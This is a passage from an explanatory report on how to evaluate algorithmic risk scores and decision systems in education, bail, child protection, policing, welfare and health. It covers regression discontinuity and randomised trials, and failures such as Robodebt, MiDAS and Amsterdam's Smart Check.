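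These figures show that the system ranks students well, but they don't measure whether a warning helps. Students with a high-risk label would probably graduate less often than others even if the label led to effective support. The researchers therefore used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off.

The system usually adds about 3 points to a student's predicted chance of graduating and labels the student high-risk if the total is below 78.5%. A student with a predicted chance of 75% is high-risk, while one with a chance of 76% is moderate-risk. The two students are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is evidence of the label's effect.

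A plain comparison of the two sides would still be slightly unfair, because students below the cut-off have somewhat lower predicted chances. The researchers therefore fitted a separate straight line to each side:

Y = α + τH + β(u − c)H + γ(u − c).

Y is 1 if the student graduates on time, u is the predicted chance plus the margin, c is the cut-off, and H is 1 for a high-risk label. The line above the cut-off has slope γ, and the line below it has slope γ + β. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off is τ, the estimated effect of the label. The method assumes that graduation rates would change smoothly at the cut-off if the label did not change there.

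Perdomo and colleagues studied only students within one percentage point of a cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They estimated that a high-risk label, rather than a moderate-risk one, raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimates apply only near the cut-offs, so they are weak evidence about students at much higher risk.

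The prediction worked, but it is unclear whether schools acted on it. About two-thirds of districts used the system regularly, and schools could respond to a high-risk label with tutoring, counselling or nothing. The estimate combines all these responses. In an earlier randomised trial in 73 schools, dropout warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades, and schools struggled to put the systems into practice.

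#### Individual scores or whole schools

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin may not need individual scores. Adding individual information such as test scores to the characteristics of a student's school and district only slightly improved the predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data from entire schools or districts offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

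The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works best for a particular kind of student, information about individual students could still be useful, though a dropout score might not identify those students. A trial could compare extra money for whole schools with the same amount spent on students with high dropout scores across the state.

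Ranking students by individual score also has a fairness problem in Wisconsin. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students had predicted chances of about 35% and non-white students about 60%. A school that helped students with the lowest predicted chances first would put these white students ahead of non-white students with the same risk.

A warning may work better when the agency specifies how to respond to it. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so we cannot credit the gain to the predictions alone.

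### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A score can come with a recommendation, which may influence officials even if it adds no information. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law that month added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

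Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the recommendation did not change. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%.

The risk levels come from a numerical score that judges did not receive, and high risk begins at a score of 14. The second comparison used this cut-off. After the law, defendants just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Defendants just above the cut-off also had a different risk label and were more likely to have earlier felony convictions. This violated the assumption of a smooth change that a simple regression discontinuity needs to attribute the whole gap to the recommendation.

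The same differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves an effect of 6.2 points after rounding, which is large given that only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases and that, after adjusting for the other cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant misses court or commits a crime.

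The effect on who left jail seems to have been much smaller. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, although it would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The difference may arise because some defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows whether defendants later came to court.

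Judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, according to slides on an earlier version of the study by Albright. An agency that checked only its algorithm for bias would miss this disparity, because it arises in the judges' decisions.

### A score for child-protection teams in Colorado

The best evidence that a score can improve outcomes comes from a Colorado county where small teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial run there with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. The figures here are from the paper's February 2026 revision.

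The algorithm estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child in foster care within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 15 means a 14% chance and a score of 20 means 48%. The score mainly summarises the family's history with child-protection services and does not use the new allegation.

Grimon and Mills randomised whole households, which kept their assignment if somebody reported them again. Teams could see scores only for households in the treatment group, and could still decide as they wished. They recorded a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

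The researchers measured harm with hospital records from across the state. These were a better measure than foster care placement, which depends on decisions by the same agency. The researchers had chosen six measures in advance.

| Hospital visits or admissions | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
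| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six estimates point to less harm, but none is significant at the 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified this index in advance. A count of the relevant hospital visits fell by 13% (p = 0.100).

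#### How the teams used the score

Teams with the tool seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, since they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower than among uninvestigated children in the control group, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Neither set of children was investigated, so the teams with the tool had probably missed fewer children in danger. Their investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

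Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. Teams with the tool mentioned custody and siblings somewhat more often in their notes, and more often distinguished past events from present ones. Nearly all the estimated reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

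Both the score and the investigations therefore seem to have helped, although workers did not follow the score automatically. The researchers think workers may have considered which children would benefit from another investigation, whereas the algorithm predicted only risk. An agency that judged the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have missed this improvement.

The estimated effect is large enough to warrant some caution, because teams investigated only about 30% of reports. If better-chosen investigations after the first report explain the whole gain, the average investigation would have to reduce harm by about 0.17 standard deviations more than before (0.05 / 0.3). That is over a third of the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. Later investigations and other services may account for part of the gain, but the true effect could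 also be smaller than the estimate.

The results on race are even less certain. Among children with below-median scores in the control group, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With the tool, teams investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

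Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between demographic groups. The researchers later traced this result to an error involving a command in their statistical software. The corrected estimates still suggest that the differences shrank by 50% to 80%, but chance could explain the reduction.

The study belongs to a wider research programme led in part by the tool's lead developer, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable. No group had decisions made by the algorithm alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that letting the algorithm decide alone would have led to worse results than giving workers the tool, but this estimate depends on modelling rather than a randomised comparison.

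### Forecasts of where crime will happen

A crime forecast has no effect unless the police respond to it, as an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, showed. In 2012 the police gave commanders in three districts maps of small areas where a model forecast property crime, while three control districts used conventional maps of past crime. The RAND Corporation's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no significant difference in property crime between the two groups.

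Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on how to respond to the forecasts, but the meetings did not take place and each district responded in its own way. Because the police did not carry out the plan as designed, the trial was not a fair test of whether the forecasts were better than ordinary maps or whether extra policing prevented much crime. With only six districts, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

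Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the accuracy of forecasts separately from the effect of patrols in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. In Kent, England, and in Los Angeles, their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. George Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham had a commercial interest in the result because they had co-founded PredPol, which sold forecasts made with this kind of algorithm.

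In Los Angeles, officers received a map each day from either an algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random, and did not know which. Patrols based on the algorithm's maps were associated with an average 7.4% fall in crime, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

The lottery determined whether the algorithm or the analysts produced the map, but not how long officers spent in the marked areas. The 7.4% figure comes from the relationship between patrol time and crime. Officers may have had more time for these areas on quiet days, when there would have been less crime anyway. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the algorithm forecast better than the analysts, but weaker evidence that using it reduced crime.

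*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021), by Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, varied how police responded to a crime forecast rather than the forecast itself. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first group, officers only learned where the software forecast crime. A marked car patrolled the forecast areas in the second group, and an unmarked car did so in the third. The fourth group continued as usual.

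Marked cars were associated with 31% less property crime than expected in the forecast areas, but the result was not statistically significant. Neither telling officers about the forecasts nor sending unmarked cars had a meaningful effect. If the reduction is real, the forecast was useful only when it led to a visible patrol. Each area was 500 feet square and had very few crimes, so even a large percentage reduction would hardly change the total for a district. No group sent marked cars to areas chosen by a simpler method, so the experiment cannot show how much the software added.

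#### What the trials imply for simulated feedback loops

The Oakland patrol simulation assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and that patrols would prevent none. The Los Angeles and Philadelphia results suggest that patrols may reduce recorded property crime, though neither is conclusive. If patrols reduce recorded crime, the next forecast will tend to send officers elsewhere, which weakens the feedback loop.

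The trials do not rule out a feedback loop for drug crime, whose records depend much more on where officers look. They were also too short to show whether patrols become fixed in the same places over several years.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analysts' maps. This suggests that the algorithm did not make existing disparities worse during the trial. But both kinds of map relied on police records, so the comparison could not detect a bias they shared. To test for a shared bias, researchers would need days or districts in which patrols did not depend on past records.

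### Lists of people at risk of gun violence

Some police forecasts concern people instead of places. In 2013 Chicago's police began piloting the Strategic Subject List, which named people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, compared 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

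Fewer than 1% of the city's homicide victims in the following year were on the list, so protecting everyone on it would have prevented few deaths. Police had little guidance on what to do with the names. The higher arrest rate may mean that officers used the list to find suspects. However, the study was not randomised, and the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

READI, a later Chicago programme, offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job, cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. It found some of the men through an algorithm, some through outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, and some through referrals from jail or prison. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men.

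The predictions were accurate enough to find men in extreme danger. Over 20 months there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group. The agency also delivered the programme, and 55% of the men who received an offer started it. But the study's main outcome, an index of three measures of serious violence, did not change significantly. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but the p-value was 0.13 after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes.

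The results were much better for men referred by outreach workers. In this group, which the researchers had planned to examine separately, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%. Both reductions remained significant after the same adjustment. The programme did not have a comparable effect on men referred by the algorithm, although they too were at very high risk.

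Outreach workers may have recognised who was ready to take up the offer, which arrest records would not show. They may also have given the men they knew more support after referral. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, because it randomised the offer of a place but not how men reached the programme. Among men referred by outreach workers, the gains were concentrated in those with higher predicted risk. This suggests using the algorithm to find people in danger and outreach workers to judge which of them the programme could help. A new trial could test this combination against either method alone.

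## Failures of deployed systems in welfare and health

Agencies often deploy systems without a trial, so outsiders learn about the effects mostly from courts, auditors and journalists, after people have complained. In each of the seven cases below, an organisation measured one thing and acted as if it had established something else.

| System | Kind | What it measured | What the organisation needed to know |
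|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rule | A year's income, spread evenly over 26 fortnights | Income in each fortnight on benefits |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | Conflicts between records | Whether a claimant had lied on purpose |
| Childcare-benefit model, Netherlands | Learned score | Features such as nationality | Whether an application was wrong |
| Welfare-fraud score, Rotterdam | Learned score | Similarity to past problem cases | Whether a person was breaking the rules |
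| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Learned score | Similarity to applications staff had found suspicious | Whether an application was wrong |
| Care-management score, United States | Learned score | Future medical costs | Medical need |
| Epic Sepsis Model, United States | Learned score | Signs in hospital records | Whether a patient had sepsis |

Programmers wrote the rules of the first two systems, and developers fitted the other five to data. No source shows that any of them used reinforcement learning.

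### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to reclaim welfare payments. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the department worked from the tax office's annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year and divide it by 26.
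2. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average is higher, ask the person to explain the difference.
4. If the person does not disprove it, calculate a debt from the average and demand repayment.

A worked example shows how this creates a false debt. According to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*, a single person without children could receive $538.80 a fortnight in unemployment benefit from September 2017. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned in a fortnight between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above $254. Suppose three people each earn $20,800 in a year, claim the full benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June, and report no earnings for those fortnights.

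Their average income is $800 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by

0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (800 − 254) = $402.60.

Over 13 fortnights, this makes an apparent debt of $5,233.80 for each of them.

| When the person earned the money | True overpayment | Debt calculated by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $1,600 a fortnight from July to December, then nothing | $0 | $5,233.80 |
| $800 every fortnight | $5,233.80 | $5,233.80 |
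| Nothing until December, then $1,600 a fortnight | $7,004.40 | $5,233.80 |

The first person was honest and owes nothing. The other two hid their earnings, and averaging gives the right debt only for the one with a steady income. All three have the same annual total, so no calculation based on it alone can tell them apart.

The department could have learned from its own records how rare steady incomes were. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation that draws on a report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, cites departmental data showing that only about 5% of people on this benefit had a stable income over a year.

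Staff had also written in the department's operating manual that averaging income over 12 months gives a wrong result for someone who worked for only part of the year. Under the manual, staff could use an annual figure only after trying every possible means of finding the actual income.

The department's pilot revealed unfinished software, poor letters and many recipients who could not deal with the department online. The official who had resisted a full launch told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that it went ahead in September 2016, while he was on leave and many faults remained. Fixing those faults would have made the process run better but would not have made the averages more accurate. Staff could have tested the rule itself by obtaining payslips for a random sample of the calculated debts.

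#### The department's defence

When criticism grew in January 2017, officials argued that averaging dated back to at least 1981. They said they used it only when people did not provide details, and that everyone had 21 days to confirm or correct the figures. But they also acknowledged that recipients now had to supply information that the department used to get from employers.

The process therefore relied on people's failure to reply as a second indicator of debt. People may fail to reply because they owe money, but also because they never saw the letter or no longer have the payslips, which could date back to the 2010–11 tax year. Victoria Legal Aid (2019) describes Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency took to cover a debt of $2,754 before she had spoken to anyone there about it. After she went to court, the agency recalculated the debt as $1.48.

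The department also planned to add a 10% penalty automatically if someone did not make contact. Its lawyers advised in June 2016 that this would not meet the legal requirement to consider whether the person had a reasonable excuse.

As with tax audits, a good prediction would have been enough to choose which files to examine, and the discrepancies could have been used for that. They could not prove that a person owed a debt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) identifies a separate group of about 202,000 people in the class action whose debts the government had assessed using payslips, bank statements and similar evidence instead of averages.

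The expected savings may have rested on a related mistake. According to a passage of the Royal Commission's report quoted by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, the department had already reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year, and these had probably yielded most of the overpayments. If staff had reviewed the most promising files first, their results would overstate what the remaining files could bring in.

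#### How the scheme ended

Early warnings did not stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, received many complaints in October 2016. Some tribunal members accepted averaging, including one in June 2016, but many other decisions rejected it.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman nevertheless concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, though the admissible evidence was too weak for criminal charges. It found that four other people had not acted corruptly.

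These findings affect how much weight to give an outside review. The Ombudsman was independent of the department but relied on officials to disclose earlier legal advice. A sample of recalculated debts would have been harder to explain away.

The government stopped relying on averages alone after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, found in September 2019 that aspects of the process broke social security law. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was flawed from the outset, was often inaccurate, and caused suffering.

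The harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme is unusually well documented. The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money and to pay a further $112 million in a 2021 settlement. The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. New evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, with $475 million in compensation. In approving it, Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

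### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. When it found a conflict between records, such as a worker and an employer giving different accounts of the same wages, it sent the worker a questionnaire. A conflict may come from a typing error or a misunderstood question, so it does not by itself prove the intent that fraud requires. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015.

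The published error rates for Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings differ widely, and all come from reviews after the system's launch. The state reviewed some of the findings in 2016 and judged 93% of them wrong. According to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had so far reversed 47.5% of cases in a review of about 28,000.

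None of these figures is the error rate for all the findings, because people with a strong case may be more likely to appeal and the agency's reviews covered different sets of cases. But even in the review with the lowest figure, nearly half of the accusations were not upheld.

The agency emphasised in 2017 that it had confirmed the other 52.5%. In autumn 2015, it had promised that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars by the time it made that promise.

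The state auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. An agency that estimates its error rate from appeals may underestimate it if people did not know they could object.

A very small test would have caught errors on the scale that the 2016 review found. At an error rate of 93%, staff who investigated 20 randomly chosen fraud findings before the agency sent them out would have found about 19 to be wrong. Checking whether accusations are true takes far fewer cases than measuring a programme's effect.

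### Dutch risk scores

The Dutch tax authority used a learned score to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check more closely. The score used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an input. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, partly for this use of nationality.

Amnesty International describes debts, unemployment, evictions, mental illness and broken marriages among the affected families. It also describes a discriminatory loop in which the model adapted to experience without meaningful human oversight and so flagged non-Dutch nationals more often.

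Amnesty calls the model "self-learning", which could mean only that developers or software refit it to the results of earlier checks. Amnesty's description does not show that the model did anything more, such as reinforcement learning.

The score also accounts for only part of the harm. Parents could have to repay an entire year's benefit over a small mistake, whether or not an algorithm had selected them. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary inquiry's report, criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. A more accurate score would have wrongly selected fewer families, but those with minor errors would still have faced ruinous repayment demands.

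The tax authority could have tested the score itself by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It could also have examined a random sample of applications the model rated as safe, which would have shown whether non-Dutch applicants made more errors or were just checked more often.

#### Rotterdam

The city of Rotterdam used a learned score to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes describe racial and gender biases that fell hardest on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have spotted the problem before launch by examining the categories in the model and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

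Rotterdam had not made even the simplest statistical check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, by the city's own account. France's family-benefits agency said it had never audited its own model for bias. Rotterdam's audit office had warned of biased outcomes in 2021, two years before Lighthouse Reports published its investigation, and the city no longer uses the model.

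A city has to start by counting who gets flagged, but a difference between groups does not by itself prove that a score is wrong, because the groups may break the rules at different rates. To separate the two explanations, the city has to investigate people chosen without regard to their scores and compare the results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures. Its model, Smart Check, rated new welfare applications to select which ones staff should investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a council of citizens advised on the design.

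The model used 15 features, none of which recorded gender, nationality or ethnicity. It was an explainable boosting machine, which is designed to show how each feature contributes to the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The developers trained the model on past investigations, which had the usual problem of selective labels. The city also admitted that staff applied the label "worth investigating" subjectively. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while staff flagged only about 7% of people in normal practice.

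This difference changes what the cut-off means. Suppose a model learns from data in which half of the cases deserve investigation, and a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case does. If only 7% of new cases deserve it and nothing else differs, the odds shrink by a factor of about 13, and the same score means a chance of roughly 9%. The cut-off would have to rise to about 0.94 to mean a 56% chance again. Smart Check's real figures would depend on how staff applied the label. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the cut-off was too low.

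#### Testing for bias before the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased, although it did not use nationality.

| First model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
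| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the second measure, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the third, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that wrongful investigations do harm and that no group should bear more of them than another.

The second row is the product of the other two. If a model keeps flagging one group more often, equalising the second row will push the figures in the third further apart, as happened in Amsterdam. A more accurate model could wrongly flag fewer people in both groups, so Lighthouse Reports' description of such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed is too strong as a general claim.

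To correct the bias, the city changed the weights of the training cases. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and among the remaining cases it did the reverse. This almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals on the test data. But full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than others to be flagged, and that gap grew.

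#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem was almost the same as under the old process. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

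It is unclear why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or part of the difference may be due to chance, since the pilot was short. Because the model completely replaced the ordinary process, the city could no longer compare the two under the same conditions. It could have made that comparison by randomly assigning half of the applications to the model and half to staff.

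The city had reasonable grounds for trying the model. According to the Algorithm Register, in tests before the pilot it treated most groups more equally than staff did and was better at finding applications worth investigating. One employee reviewed every flag, another investigated, and a third decided on the application. An article on the Pulitzer Center's website reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was proud of its potential to improve efficiency and remove bias. A critic in the same article saw "fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people.

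Smart Check failed, but the evaluation worked because the city measured the results of a limited pilot and acted on them. The city also hoped that checking applications early would keep people from building up debts, but this remained untested. Neither the share of correct flags nor the balance between groups can show whether an investigation has that effect.

### Medical cost as a proxy for need

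Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, used records from one large hospital to test a widely used commercial score that predicts patients' costs. American care programmes use such predictions to choose patients.

The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year per Black patient than per white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

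The researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how many places the proxy had given to healthier patients over sicker ones, but it does not measure how much worse anyone's health became as a result.

The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A simple check had caught the error by taking patients with the same score and comparing them on a second measure of the goal. An agency can run this check on any proxy before launch, as long as it collects the second measure.

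Even the corrected score would rank patients by need, not by how much the programme would help them.

#### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

Some deployed scores do not even predict well. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used for warning doctors about sepsis. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

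Random alerts for 18% of a hospital's patients would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 33%, less than twice as many. So many alerts can also lead doctors to ignore them, including the correct ones. A hospital could have measured the model's performance by running it silently on its own patients for a few months and comparing the alerts with later diagnoses.

Other sepsis systems have done better. Liu and colleagues mention some that led to more treatment, and one whose introduction was followed by lower mortality. The drop in mortality was found by comparing periods before and after the system was introduced, so other changes in the hospital may explain it.

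### What case reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often such systems fail, because journalists and courts investigate where people have complained, and a score that works attracts little attention. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) acknowledges that earlier reporting had covered the worst uses of the technology, many of them poorly designed.

Most case reports also count an algorithm's mistakes without a comparison group, so they do not show whether people would have been better off without it. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, wrongly investigated women more often than men before there was any model. This comparison is central to judging a score that changes the order of investigations, but it matters less for Robodebt, because the legal objection does not depend on how many mistakes officials would have made otherwise.

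The missing check is also easy to name after a failure, and nobody knows how many useful systems the same checks would have delayed or blocked. But most of the checks suggested here take little work, since they involve a few dozen or a few hundred cases and information that the organisation already holds or has the power to request.

A case report can establish how a failure happened. The Robodebt debts were false because the scheme averaged annual income to assess fortnightly benefits, and the same arithmetic would produce false debts in any country that did this. The American care score was biased because spending differed between groups with equal needs, so a hospital without that difference may not have the problem.

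### What a policy that keeps learning would add

A bandit or reinforcement learning system could repeat all of these errors, and a badly chosen reward could make them worse. Suppose an agency wrongly bills each person in two groups of 100 for a $2,000 debt. In the first group, 80 people find their payslips and disprove the debt, while in the second only 20 do, perhaps because more of them are ill or have moved. If everyone else pays, the agency collects $40,000 from the first group and $160,000 from the second. A fixed rule would keep sending letters to both groups, but a bandit rewarded for money recovered would shift its letters to the second.

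A second danger is that the system may record unchecked cases as correct. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 applicants both have errors in 5% of their applications. Staff check 300 applicants at random in the first group and 100 in the second, and find 15 and 5 errors respectively. If the next version of the model treats unchecked applications as correct, the groups appear to have error rates of 1.5% and 0.5%, so the first looks three times as risky. If the model learns only from the checked applications, both rates are 5%, but only because staff chose whom to check at random within each group.

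Tests before launch lose their value faster when a policy keeps changing. Amsterdam's developers changed the training weights once, and the result in the live pilot was unlike anything in their earlier tests. An agency whose policy changes every week cannot rely on a fairness report about the first version. It would have to repeat the fairness test regularly on a random sample of cases and be able to return to an earlier version.

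Learning can help if the feedback is accurate. In the example of the false debts, the agency could have staff confirm each debt from payslips before counting it as a success. The reward would then be zero in both groups. If the reward also subtracted the cost of each letter, the bandit would learn to stop sending them, as long as doing nothing was one of its options.

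## What evaluation standards and current rules require

Agencies that want to know whether a system improves outcomes can use existing standards of proof. Evaluators of job training, crime prevention and schooling have long graded studies by how convincingly they show that a programme caused a result. Two of their grading systems are specific enough to apply to studies of learned policies.

### The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale

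Criminologists at the University of Maryland devised a five-level scale in the 1990s. What Works Growth's *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* sets out a slightly stricter version, which this British centre uses to screen studies of local economic policy:

1. Researchers compare treated with untreated people, or the same people before and after, and adjust for nothing.
2. They make the same comparison but adjust for recorded differences.
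3. They compare the change in the treated group with the change in a similar untreated group over the same period.
4. They use something close to chance, such as a cut-off score, that decided who was treated.
5. They assign people to groups by lottery.

The centre's reviews include only studies that could reach level 3 or higher. This rule would exclude the comparison that made coaching seem to add 56 percentage points instead of 1.

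What Works Growth's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* gives each study two scores, one for the best its design could achieve and one for how well the researchers carried it out. A randomised trial starts at 5. Its second score falls to 4 if randomisation failed to produce similar groups, too many people left the study, or the control group was exposed to the programme. It falls to 3 if two or more of these problems are severe. A study that compares people on either side of a cut-off scores 4 if only the treatment changes at the cut-off and people cannot manipulate which side they fall on. A level 3 study drops to 2 if the two groups would have followed different trends without the programme. The guide does not score impact modelling.

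### The What Works Clearinghouse

The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education founded in 2002, reviews education research and gives each finding one of three ratings: "meets standards without reservations", "meets standards with reservations" or "does not meet standards". According to REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with ESSA*, well-run experiments that lost few participants can receive the top rating, as can well-run cut-off studies, which the Maryland scale places below trials. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Criteria* (2019) puts good non-randomised comparisons and experiments that lost many participants in the middle category.

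Reviewers look at two kinds of attrition. Overall attrition is the share of all participants missing from the final analysis, and What Works Clearinghouse defines differential attrition as the difference in that share between the two groups. If a study is not randomised, reviewers also check whether the groups were similar at the start.

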